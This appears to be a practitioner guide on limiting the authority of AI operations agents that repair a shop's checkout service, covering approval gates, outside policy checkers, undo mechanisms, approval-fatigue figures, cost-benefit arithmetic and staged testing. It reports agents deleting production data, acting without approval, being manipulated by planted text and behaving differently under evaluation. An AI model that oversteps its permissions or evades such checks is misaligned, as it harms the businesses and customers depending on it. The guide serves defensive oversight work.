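Repeated requests cost more. With the example's settings, a second request immediately after the first costs 25% more. This slows a deceived agent that keeps asking for access, but also an honest one that retries after temporary errors.

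The rate at which access uses up the budget doesn't reflect how much damage it could do. In the same session, one minute of administrator access would use 27 units, less than four minutes of write access would, yet one minute is enough to delete the orders database. The proposal acknowledges that its budget limits exposure but not harm, and recommends forbidding irreversible operations or requiring approval for each one.

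Nobody has published a trial of the full scheme. The proposal includes a short simulation, with numbers chosen to show how the scheme behaves. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the part that shows agents how much privilege each tool has. The team, which includes all three of the proposal's authors, ran eight models on the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. It added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", but did not enforce any restrictions.

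The labels reduced premature use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed use of the stronger tool until the agent had tried the weaker ones. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks an agent completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. These results support showing agents the labels, but the experiments didn't test the budget, leases or ceiling.

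### When a narrow credential delays a repair

Narrow credentials can prolong an outage. Suppose the shop's traffic has grown and the only quick repair is to raise the database's connection limit from 200 to 250. The scoped-repair policy doesn't allow this, so customers can't pay until an engineer responds.

The owner can approve an envelope of permissions for such cases in advance. While an alert is open, it might let the agent obtain a 15-minute permission to raise that one limit to no more than 250. AWS recommends this kind of just-in-time access, withdrawn automatically when the operation ends. The agent doesn't hold the permission between incidents, but an attacker who deceives the agent during an incident can make it request the permission. The owner therefore has to include the whole envelope when tracing the agent's effective authority. An envelope also covers only repairs that someone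 foresaw.

For other faults, the shop needs emergency, or "break-glass", access, which is a powerful credential that the engineer on duty can activate but the agent cannot. Activating it should alert the rest of the team, start a detailed record and set an expiry time. It has to work when the normal login system is down, so the team should store it separately and practise using it. The drawbacks are that the shop has another powerful credential to protect from theft and still has to wait for a person.

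The owner can estimate that wait. If 5 of the shop's 50 incidents a year need more authority than the narrow grant allows, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, the grant adds 100 minutes of outage a year. These figures are invented, but the shop can get its own from past incidents. It can then compare the lost sales with the damage an agent could do with the administrator grant.

If engineers need emergency access every week, the ordinary grant is probably too narrow. AWS warns against widening permissions after each access error without investigating, because temporary additions tend to stay. It also recommends a review every quarter. Its IAM Access Analyzer can draft a narrower policy from records of what an identity has used. The owner should check such drafts against the emergency plan, because a permission needed only in a rare disaster will look unused.

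## Choose which actions it may take alone, with approval or never

A credential determines which operations are possible, but the owner must also decide which of them the agent may carry out without asking. That depends on whether someone can reverse the action, how far its effects reach and what a delay would cost. The owner can sort each action by applying these rules in order:

1. **Never:** a mistake could permanently destroy or expose something the shop can't afford to lose, or the action changes the controls on the agent itself. The agent may prepare the action, but an engineer carries it out.
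2. **Alone:** the harness can undo the action within minutes, its effects stay inside the checkout service, and waiting would prolong the outage.
3. **With approval:** everything else.

The agent's own controls include its permissions, its approval gates and its audit log. If it could edit an approval gate, it could let itself do anything behind that gate. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) calls this power control-plane authority and distinguishes it from local repairs such as rerunning a test. The paper reviews publicly documented systems for testing and releasing software, none of which let an agent change deployment policies or approval gates without a person's consent. It also warns that small extensions of authority, each reasonable on its own, can add up until the agent in effect governs releases.

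### Ten common operations

| Operation | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of delay | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one pod | Yes, in about a minute | One of 12 pods | Outage continues | Alone |
| Roll back to the last good version | Yes, by redeploying | Checkout service | Outage continues | Alone |
| Add pods, up to 18 | Yes | Checkout service and its database connections | Slow or failed payments | Alone |
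| Switch off an optional feature, such as gift cards | Yes, at once | Customers who use it | Outage continues | Alone, for features on a list |
| Edit a checkout setting | Yes, if the harness saved the old value | Depends on the setting | Outage may continue | Approval, or alone within a fixed range |
| Switch to the standby database | Partly, since the newest orders may be missing | Every service that uses the database | Outage continues | Approval |
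| Publish a notice to customers | No | Everyone who reads it | Customers wait for news | Approval |
| Change the database schema | Sometimes only from a backup | Every program that uses the tables | Usually small | Never |
| Delete a volume | Only if a copy survives | All the data on it | Usually none | Never |
| Change an access policy | Yes, but not what someone did with the access | Anything the policy covers | Usually small | Never |

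A schema change can be as harmless as adding an empty column, but the script that makes it can contain any database command. These changes are rarely urgent, so an engineer can read the script and run it. AWS recommends human approval for irreversible actions. The owner should be stricter about the most harmful of these because approvers miss many dangerous requests.

The scoped-repair policy already covers the first three operations. The broker needs a further permission for each of the others that the owner wants the agent to perform. Permission for an approved action should expire once the action is complete.

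### The same command in different classes

The table lists typical cases, but a command's class can change with its target and the state of the system. The Kubernetes command that sets the number of checkout pods adds capacity if the number is 14 and shuts down the checkout if it is zero. Restarting one of 12 healthy pods barely affects customers, while restarting the only healthy one stops all sales. A rollback is normally safe, but the old version may fail if the new release removed a database column it needs.

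The check therefore has to consider the operation, its arguments, the exact target and the target's current state, rather than only whether the command is on a permitted list. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a checker that works this way for a coding agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the checker receives the repository's current status. It also looks up where a code upload would go, because an upload that is routine for a team's private repository would leak the code if the repository were public.

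For the checkout, the broker should read the state immediately before it acts. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a restart, the other 11 pods may have failed by then.

### Put the check outside the model

The model that proposes an action shouldn't decide whether that action can be taken alone, needs approval or is forbidden, because the mistake or planted text that led to a bad proposal can also lead to a bad classification. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from SANS, a security training organisation, that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden."

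The SRE-Marathon benchmark includes a working example of an outside check. Tian and colleagues gave the agents 19 tools, including ones for restarting, scaling and rolling back services. Every call that would change the system passes through a policy layer, which checks the target, confines the action to the benchmark's resources and limits what the agent can do each time it runs. The layer also records attempts at forbidden operations, such as deleting the benchmark's namespace or reading protected secrets, and a single attempt halves the score for the whole run.

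The benchmark also measures how risky the agent's changes were:

risk = (n_out + n_forb) / (n_exec + n_forb),

where n_exec is the number of changes the agent made, n_out is how many fell outside the services the incident affected, and n_forb is the number of forbidden attempts. An agent that made 18 changes, three of them outside the affected services, and attempted two forbidden operations would have a risk of 5/20, or 25%. The checkout owner can track the same figure, since a blocked attempt does no damage but is evidence of what the agent would do with a wider grant.

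*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits the agent's planner to proposing seven kinds of recovery action. A small separate program checks each proposal's scope, type of effect and any conflicts. If it rejects one, it returns the rule that the proposal broke, and the planner gets up to three attempts. The agent can still choose the wrong action from those permitted.

Amazon is also trying to prove in advance that agents will obey such rules. On 1 December 2026, it released a preview of AWS Greenlight, which turns a company's limits into formal rules and uses mathematical logic to verify that agents cannot break them. According to Wheatley, AWS presents this as a way to replace repeated testing and reduce the time agents spend waiting for people. But a proof covers only the rule as written, so if the owner forgets to forbid scaling to zero, an agent could still shut down the checkout.

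### Use undo to allow more

If the harness can reliably reverse an action, the owner can let the agent try it without asking. Stratus, a repair system that Yinfang Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, makes this part of every repair. It treats a repair as a transaction, a group of changes that the system either keeps or reverses together. Its safety condition, called transactional no-regression, requires that a repair never leave the system worse than it was before. If s is the state before the repair, s′ the state afterwards and σ a measure of how severe the failure is, the changes stand only if

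σ(s′) ≤ σ(s).

Otherwise, Stratus undoes them and the agent tries something else. Suppose the checkout agent adds four pods and the share of failed payments rises from 40% to 55%. Stratus returns the system to 12 pods, and the agent can try the rollback next.

Stratus repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks with simulated cloud faults. SREGym, a later study by Clark and colleagues that shares some authors with Stratus, used Stratus in two of its four pairings of agent and model. It compared whole agents, so its repair rates of about 40% to 79% can't show how much the undo loop contributed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for this and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

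The no-regression condition also depends on what σ measures. Restoring an insecure version of the checkout could satisfy the condition by bringing failed payments down to zero. The condition applies to the state at the end of a repair, so customers may still suffer while the agent tries a bad repair. It can protect only against changes that the system can reverse.

### How well agents recover

Even a reversible action can go wrong if the agent can't tell whether it happened. A program may carry out a request and then lose the connection before confirming that it did. If the agent then repeats the request, it may charge a customer twice.

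*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such lost confirmations. It ran every task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the fault, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. The main study used 12 tasks and two small Llama models, with 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed the task in 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the pairs where they had done so. When the method was simply to retry, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

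Larger commercial models also recovered less often than they completed tasks, so the gap isn't limited to small models. But the main study tested lost confirmations, so its rates don't measure how often an agent can reverse a change it should never have made.

In some tasks, the receiving system prevented duplicates. When a request carried a unique key and the server used it to ignore repeats, the agents always recovered and caused no duplicates. Only three of the 12 tasks had such a server, so the keys reduced duplicates only to 45.4% across all tasks. In a task that changed a schema, a database rule also blocked every duplicate by rejecting repeats of the same change.

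The checkout broker can avoid much of this problem by accepting requests that specify a desired state. If the confirmation of a request to "set the number of pods to 14" is lost, repeating the request does no harm, whereas repeating "add two pods" would leave the service with 16. A restart has no such end state, so the broker should check whether the pod has already restarted before trying again.

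### What nobody can undo

Sah and colleagues divide effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. A compensatable effect remains, but a second action can make up for it. For example, the shop can refund a double charge, although the customer may have needed the money in the meantime.

Data leaks and sent messages can't be undone. The shop can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's home address. Deleting a message doesn't erase other copies or make people who have read it forget it. The owner therefore has to use controls that work beforehand, such as masking the data or having a person read the notice before it is sent.

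The owner can sometimes make a destructive action reversible, as Railway did by delaying more deletions after the PocketOS incident. A team can also rename a database table and delete it a month later, or copy a setting before changing it. The owner can then move the operation into a less restrictive class if the team has practised undoing it and the agent can't delete the saved copy.

### What a 93% approval rate means

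An approval gate reduces risk only if the approver rejects at least some unsafe actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many prompts.

The figure shows that the prompts seldom change what the agent does, but it can't show how many approvals were careless. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of all requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the accepted actions were dangerous. Reviewers may also give less attention to prompts about routine coding commands than to a request to change a live database.

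Anthropic has since published stronger evidence, along with a higher approval rate of 97%. In a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer on duty may be more careful.

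Auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those. They refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943.

This doesn't mean the owner can replace the approver with a model. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, Anthropic's checker missed 17%. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

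The owner can use an automated check to stop obvious dangers, so that the engineer reviews only the few actions in the approval class. Asking the engineer to approve a whole repair may also work better than asking about each command. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they preferred another approach, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely. The harness must then compare every later command with the approved plan, because the agent could depart from it.

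### What the approver must see

When an agent picks the wrong target, the mistake is hard to catch because the command looks normal. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. An approval prompt that showed only the delete command and the job's name would have given the user little reason to object.

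For the checkout agent, an approval request should show:

- the exact operation, with the values before and after
- the target's full name, its owner and whether it is in production
- what currently depends on it, such as payments in the past five minutes
- how the agent chose the target
- how to undo the change, and how long that would take

The harness should fill in every part of an approval request except the agent's explanation, using sources that outsiders can't write to. An agent that has mistaken production for staging will repeat the mistake in its summary. In the PocketOS case, a request to delete "the staging volume" might have seemed reasonable, but one showing that the volume held the production database and its backups would have exposed the error.

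The gate also has to be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. The owner can test this by rejecting a harmless request and checking that the action doesn't run. If nobody answers a real request, the harness should leave the system unchanged and call a second engineer.

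### When waiting costs more than it saves

Let q be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, c the chance that the approver catches it, L the loss it would cause, w the minutes of waiting and D the cost of each minute. An approval gate is worth the delay if

q × c × L > w × D.

Suppose an outage costs the shop $100 a minute and an engineer takes 15 minutes to answer an approval request, so waiting costs $1,500. Suppose also that one in five of the agent's proposed rollbacks is wrong, a wrong one costs $1,000 before the harness undoes it, and the approver catches half of the wrong ones. Requiring approval then saves an average of $100 per request, which is less than the $1,500 lost by waiting, so the agent should roll back without approval.

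Switching to the standby database might be wrong in 10% of cases and cost $40,000 in lost orders each time it is. An agent acting alone would then cause an expected loss of $4,000 per switch. An approver who catches 80% of the errors saves $3,200 of that, which is worth the delay. One who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, saves $544. Removing the approval step still wouldn't be safe, because the expected loss would return to the full $4,000. The owner should improve the approval request or have an engineer make the switch.

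All of these figures except the 13.6% are invented, and the shop can replace them with its own. The shop can shorten the wait by calling the engineer as soon as the alert fires, while the agent is still investigating.

### What the cloud vendors allow by default

Until August 2026, Amazon's operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, could open tickets and support cases but otherwise only read resources, according to AWS's security documentation. AWS has since let it make other changes with approval. Azure SRE Agent can make changes from the start if its owner gives it the "Privileged" permission level.

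| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Resources across AWS services, through a read-only role | Resources that its roles cover, without asking |
| What it may change by default | Only tickets and support cases | Azure resources that its roles cover, after approval |
| What the owner can switch on | Changes from AWS's list of supported actions | Autonomous mode, which removes the wait for approval |
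| Who approves | An operator, for every change | An SRE Agent Administrator, or nobody in Autonomous mode |
| What it can't do even with approval | Delete resources, alter permission boundaries or pass a role to another service | Anything its roles don't allow |

In AWS, the owner has to register a role for making changes and then enable changes. AWS's ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows nearly everything, including deletions, except changes to identities, credentials and the organisation's accounts. But according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), an engineer's account that quotes the AWS user guide, each approval gives the agent only temporary credentials for one operation on the resources the operator approved. AWS's software also refuses deletions even if the operator consents, because AWS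 says people should delete resources themselves, using their own credentials.

Takayama also tried two repairs. The agent restored a missing network route after approval, but it couldn't restore a deleted firewall rule because that operation wasn't on the list. The owner should test the repairs the shop needs before relying on the agent. A narrower role defined by the owner would also prevent deletions if AWS's software ever failed to block them.

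Azure's agent has a broader range of commands. It can run any operation available in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. A demonstration site that summarises Microsoft's documentation lists Review as the default and SRE Agent Administrators as the only users who can approve actions. The system enforces approval for operations on Azure infrastructure, but Microsoft treats other actions separately. An owner who connects the agent to a chat or ticketing system should check whether its actions there also wait for approval.

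Neither default protects the data the agent reads. AWS's agent doesn't filter personal information from its summaries, and AWS tells customers to redact that information before it enters their logs. For the checkout, AWS's defaults are close to the read-only grant. Azure's Review mode is closer to scoped repair with approval for every change. Autonomous mode would suit an agent only if its roles allow no actions outside the "alone" class.

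### Does the theory of least autonomy help?

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege overlooks what several agents can do together. The theory places a company's resources in a tree of organisational units and defines the blast radius between two actions, a and b, on different resources as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F, from 1 to 2, rises with their sensitivity. If the checkout and the payroll system have only the whole company in common, D is 0 and d is between 0.5 and 1. For two services in the same department, D is 1 and d is between 0.125 and 0.25.

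This measure can't sort individual actions. Restarting the orders database and deleting it affect the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. Parisel says the measure is "not an operation-severity metric". The security owner also has to choose the threshold above which a combination counts as high impact.

The theory is more useful for checking who approves what. It treats two agents as linked if their combined permissions reach the threshold and they can either communicate or one can write something the other reads. The second agent's actions then count as part of the first agent's autonomy. Suppose the owner has a second agent approve the checkout agent's requests. If the checkout agent can send it messages, a deceived checkout agent may be able to persuade it to approve. The owner can apply this idea without the formula. If two agents can influence each other, approval by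 one shouldn't count as an independent check on the other.

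## Compare the candidate grants, then test the chosen one

Approval rules reduce the risk of a grant, but the owner still has to decide whether faster repairs are worth the risk that remains. The owner can work out one sum for each grant, averaged over incidents:

net value = faster repair − mistakes − manipulation − disclosure − approvals.

The expected loss from each outcome is its probability multiplied by its cost. The sum, measured relative to the read-only grant, gives the value of each step up in authority.

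### What each step up is worth

Every figure in this example is an assumption. The shop is busier than the one in the approval example, so an outage costs it $1,000 a minute. It has 50 incidents a year. The scoped-repair grant shortens half the incidents by 20 minutes, because the agent no longer has to wait for an engineer. The administrator grant does the same for a further 5% of incidents, but it also lets the agent destroy the orders and their backups, or leak the whole customer database. Either would cost $10 million. Let p be the probability of such a loss in any one incident.

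| Average per incident | From read-only to scoped-repair | From scoped-repair to administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Faster repair | 50% × 20 min × $1,000 = $10,000 | 5% × 20 min × $1,000 = $1,000 |
| Mistakes | 10% × $5,000 = $500 | Part of the $10 million loss |
| Manipulation | 0.5% × $50,000 = $250 | Part of the $10 million loss |
| Disclosure | None, since the agent reads the same data | Part of the $10 million loss |
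| Approvals | Half an hour of an engineer's time = $50 | No change |
| Net value | $9,200 | $1,000 − p × $10 million |

The step to scoped repair is worth taking under a wide range of assumptions. A mistake here adds five minutes to the outage, and it would have to add 97 minutes to cancel the gain. The step is not worth taking if the agent rarely succeeds. The losses and approvals total $800, so the agent has to shorten at least 4% of incidents to cover them. The agents in SREGym easily exceeded that rate, but no method in the SRE-Marathon stress test reached it.

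The step to administrator breaks even when p × $10 million = $1,000, or p = 1/10,000. The table leaves out any extra small mistakes, which favours the wider grant. Even so, the owner has little reason to believe p is that low. In Incident-Arena, agents changed a protected database setting in about 1.7% of trials. Few such changes would destroy a shop's orders, but the administrator grant would lose money if more than about one in 170 did.

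### The rule of three

The owner might hope to show by testing that the loss is rarer than 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the owner needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 1/10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 50 incidents a year, that would take 600 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

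Simulating incidents is faster than waiting for real ones, but 30,000 is ten times as many as Incident-Arena ran across all ten models. The trials also have to resemble the real system, including the forgotten tokens and mislabelled volumes that cause the worst losses. The owner can't deliberately include these faults without knowing about them, and would fix any they knew about.

### Figures that change the answer

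The break-even rate is the extra gain per incident divided by the loss. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Extra gain per incident | Break-even rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| An outage costs $100 a minute | $100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Emergency access leaves only 5 minutes to save | $250 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
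| Wider access helps in 20% of incidents | $4,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Each incident it helps with would otherwise last four more hours | $12,000 | 1 in 830 | 2,500 |
| The worst loss is $100,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Four-hour delays, and the worst loss is $100,000 | $12,000 | 1 in 8 | 25 |

Limiting the possible loss changes the answer most, and it makes the number of trials needed practical. Keeping a copy of the orders in a separate account might reduce the loss from a deletion from $10 million to $100,000, the cost of a 100-minute restore. The copy wouldn't reduce the loss from a leak, so the owner would also have to block the agent's access to customer records, and the agent would then no longer have the administrator grant.

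In an expected-value calculation, a $10 million loss once in 10,000 incidents also counts the same as losing $1,000 every time. A shop that the large loss would bankrupt should require a rate of such losses well below break-even. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly treat safety as a hard constraint, so no gain elsewhere can offset any worsening in an agent's safety scores. They point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly the three billion test hours needed to verify that rate, so engineers must get most of that assurance from the design.

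### When nobody can estimate the loss

A calculation that relies on a single estimate of p, the probability of a rare loss, gives false precision. Nobody can say whether p is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000, and against an attacker there may be no stable rate, because the attacker chooses when to strike and adapts after each failure.

With a break-even rate, the owner only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below 1 in 10,000. An owner who can't judge that has no grounds for the wider grant. The break-even rates for scoped repair are much easier to judge, because that grant would be worthwhile even if the agent made a five-minute mistake in every incident, or if an attacker succeeded in almost one incident in five.

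A hard cap on damage lowers the requirement further. If the broker allows only reversible operations and an engineer can undo the worst of them within ten minutes, the loss is at most about $10,000 per incident. That equals the average gain from scoped repair, so if the worst happened every time, the grant would roughly break even. AWS recommends organisation-wide rules that apply to every agent account, regardless of the permissions a task receives. The cap belongs at that level, where a change to one agent's policy can't remove it.

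A cap can be worthless if the trace behind it misses even one access token in a log. Caps also work poorly for disclosure because restoring a backup can't undo the leak of an address, so in that case the owner has to limit how many records the agent can see.

### The case for wider authority

Withholding authority can also cause harm. Suppose the faults outside the checkout namespace happen at night, and each lasts four hours because nobody with enough access is awake. If they make up 5% of 50 incidents a year, the shop loses ten hours of sales annually, or $600,000. If the $10 million loss had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per incident, its expected cost would be only $50,000 a year. An owner who refused the administrator grant would then lose 12 times as much as the refusal was expected to save. The case for granting access is stronger for a service such as emergency calls, where an outage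 can kill people.

The calculation depends on p, which nobody has established. With four-hour delays, the administrator grant loses money if p is above 1 in 830. The calculation also compares that grant only with doing nothing about the overnight delays. For much less than $600,000 a year, the shop could pay engineers to be on call with emergency access, or approve a narrow extra permission for each fault it can foresee. Either would recover most of the lost sales without exposing the backups.

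Wider authority is justified when people can't respond in time, the faults are too varied to foresee, and the owner has already capped the loss. The checkout service meets none of these conditions yet, so its owner should choose scoped repair and decide what to add based on where that grant fails.

### What official guidance allows

National cybersecurity agencies advise against broad grants. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced the guidance on 1 May.

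The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out repairing a live checkout and limit the owner to the read-only grant. But the guidance also recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing both after failures, which would make little sense if agents could never do more than trivial work. A reasonable reading is that a rollback counts as low-risk once the owner has limited the damage it can do and tested how to undo it, but that work on the orders database does not.

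Several of its recommendations match the scoped-repair policy. People, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agent cannot write to its own logs, and a person must approve any log deletion. When the agent is uncertain, it stops and calls someone. The advice to have several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions is weaker, because agents that read the same planted text may all make the same mistake.

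In August, the directorate repeated its warning after an AI assistant, trying to book gym classes for a user, changed a booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) notes that the assistant could not reverse the removal. The stakes were small, but unapproved changes that an agent cannot reverse are also the concern with operations agents.

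The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet finished any guidance on how much authority an agent should have. It is writing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence".

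Its work on agent identity is also at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre is still taking comments and has not yet decided whether a demonstration project would help (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A series of posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), has begun to set out principles.

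Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists companies' most frequent requests to NIST, which include an overlay for agents, scoped credentials, fixed rules that software enforces, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight that increases with risk. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency have published ten voluntary practices for responding to rogue-agent incidents.

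The joint guidance contains no acceptable failure rate, so the owner has to set one and find out whether the agent meets it.

### Four stages of testing

Each stage gives the agent a little more power to do harm. The sample sizes and thresholds are examples.

| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Proposes repairs for 100 past incidents, five times each | At least half of its proposals would have worked, and it never requests a forbidden operation |
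| Shadow | Works on 25 live incidents beside the engineers, without acting | Its correct proposals come early enough to save the assumed 20 minutes |
| Staging | Repairs 300 planted faults in a test copy, some with attacks | It causes no damage that the harness can't undo |
| Small part of production | Repairs a separate deployment that serves 5% of customers | It completes 20 incidents without triggering a stopping rule |

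To replay an incident, the harness gives the agent the telemetry up to the moment it asks and hides everything engineers wrote afterwards. Replaying each incident several times shows whether the agent is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that repairs an incident in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the owner also has to check the success rate.

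The owner can also rerun the incidents with tools that time out, fields in a different order or a reworded alert. If the agent repairs 80 incidents normally and 60 when tools time out, its robustness to faults is 60/80, or 0.75. Replay is limited because a recording doesn't change in response to the agent's actions.

In the **shadow** stage, the agent now receives live alerts, and the broker records whether it would have allowed each request but carries out none of them. Engineers shouldn't see the agent's proposals until they have finished their own repair, or the agent will influence the result it is being compared with. This stage tests the 20-minute saving that the whole comparison depends on. It provides little evidence about rare harm, because after 25 incidents without a dangerous proposal, the true rate could still be 11%.

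**In staging**, the owner can test the same agent on the same fault under each of the three grants, an experiment that published research lacks. The results would replace the assumption that administrator access helps in a further 5% of incidents. Before the test, the owner should check the test copy for any path to production, since the PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted live data. A fake administrator token that grants no access and raises an alarm when used will show whether the agent uses credentials it finds.

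If 300 independent, realistic trials produce no irreversible damage, the rate of such damage is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so good conduct in staging is weaker evidence than the same conduct in production.

Under a grant limited to a **small part of production**, when an incident hits the whole checkout, the agent repairs the deployment that serves 5% of customers and an engineer repairs the rest. The shop can then compare their repair times directly, and a mistake that closes the small deployment costs about $50 a minute. The two deployments share the orders database, so the broker has to count the connections of both before it lets the agent add pods. The owner should enable one operation at a time, starting with restarts.

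The live stages need 45 incidents, which take most of a year to accumulate. Vendors release new models more often than that, and a better benchmark score doesn't show that the old model's results apply to the new one. Rabanser and colleagues found, across 15 models and two benchmarks, that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Each time the model changes, the owner should repeat replay and staging in full, then run a short shadow period before the agent acts again.

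### Measures and stopping rules

Once the agent is working, five measures show whether the grant is too narrow, too wide or badly enforced.

| Measure | How to count it | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | Justified requests that the broker refused, as a share of all justified requests | The same operation causes three in a quarter |
| Unused permissions | Operations the agent hasn't used for 90 days | No test incident needs them either |
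| Out-of-scope attempts | Requests outside the policy, per incident | The rate rises after a change of model or instructions |
| Approval load | Requests per incident, and the wait for each | There are more than three per incident |
| Time to revoke | From the order to withdraw access until the last call that succeeds | It takes more than a minute |

An engineer has to review refused requests to tell a false denial from an out-of-scope attempt. If the agent made 40 justified requests in a quarter and the broker refused six, the false-denial rate is 15%. Before adding the missing operation, the owner should repeat the earlier trace and rating for it, since a permission that would have helped six times may also give the agent access to the backups.

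Approval load doesn't measure the quality of the approvals. The owner can measure quality by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the broker will never carry out, and counting how often the engineer rejects it.

The owner can measure how long revocation takes by withdrawing the agent's credential in the middle of a staging repair. Slow revocation matters most when damage builds up. During a one-minute delay, an agent that can make one change a second could make 60 more, while an agent held to the scoped-repair policy's four restarts an hour could do almost nothing.

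The owner should write the stopping rules before the test starts, because people are tempted to excuse a failure after months of work. The agent should return to read-only access at once if it uses a credential it found, tries to change its own permissions or logs, or sends customer data to the wrong place. It gets its authority back only after someone has found the cause and the agent has passed staging again.

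For less serious errors, the stopping rule should use a count, such as stopping after two forbidden changes in the first 20 incidents. An agent that makes a forbidden change in 20% of incidents, near the worst rate that Incident-Arena implies, would trigger this rule 93% of the time. An agent with a 4% rate would also trigger it 19% of the time. Waiting for a third forbidden change would stop fewer good agents but let more bad ones continue.

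The harness can apply these rules automatically, as the joint guidance recommends. An attacker could then trigger a stop to disable the agent during an outage. The shop would lose the 20 minutes the agent saves, which is acceptable if the same event also calls an engineer.

### Who is responsible for what

The shop can't run all of these controls alone. The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work among the companies involved.

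| Party | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Documenting the model's origin and abilities, and announcing material changes to it |
| Agent developer | Checks before each tool call, rate limits, test environments, and a stop mechanism outside the agent's control |
| Deployer (the shop) | Limits suited to its own systems, the degree of autonomy, approval rules and the thresholds for stepping in |
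| Cloud platform | Isolated environments, and credentials that work only inside them |
| Outside evaluator | Independent tests under realistic conditions |

If the shop builds its own harness, it also takes on the agent developer's duties. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its changes. That may be the shop, the cloud platform or both, so they should agree in advance who will do it. Otherwise the shop could be left waiting for its host, as PocketOS was.

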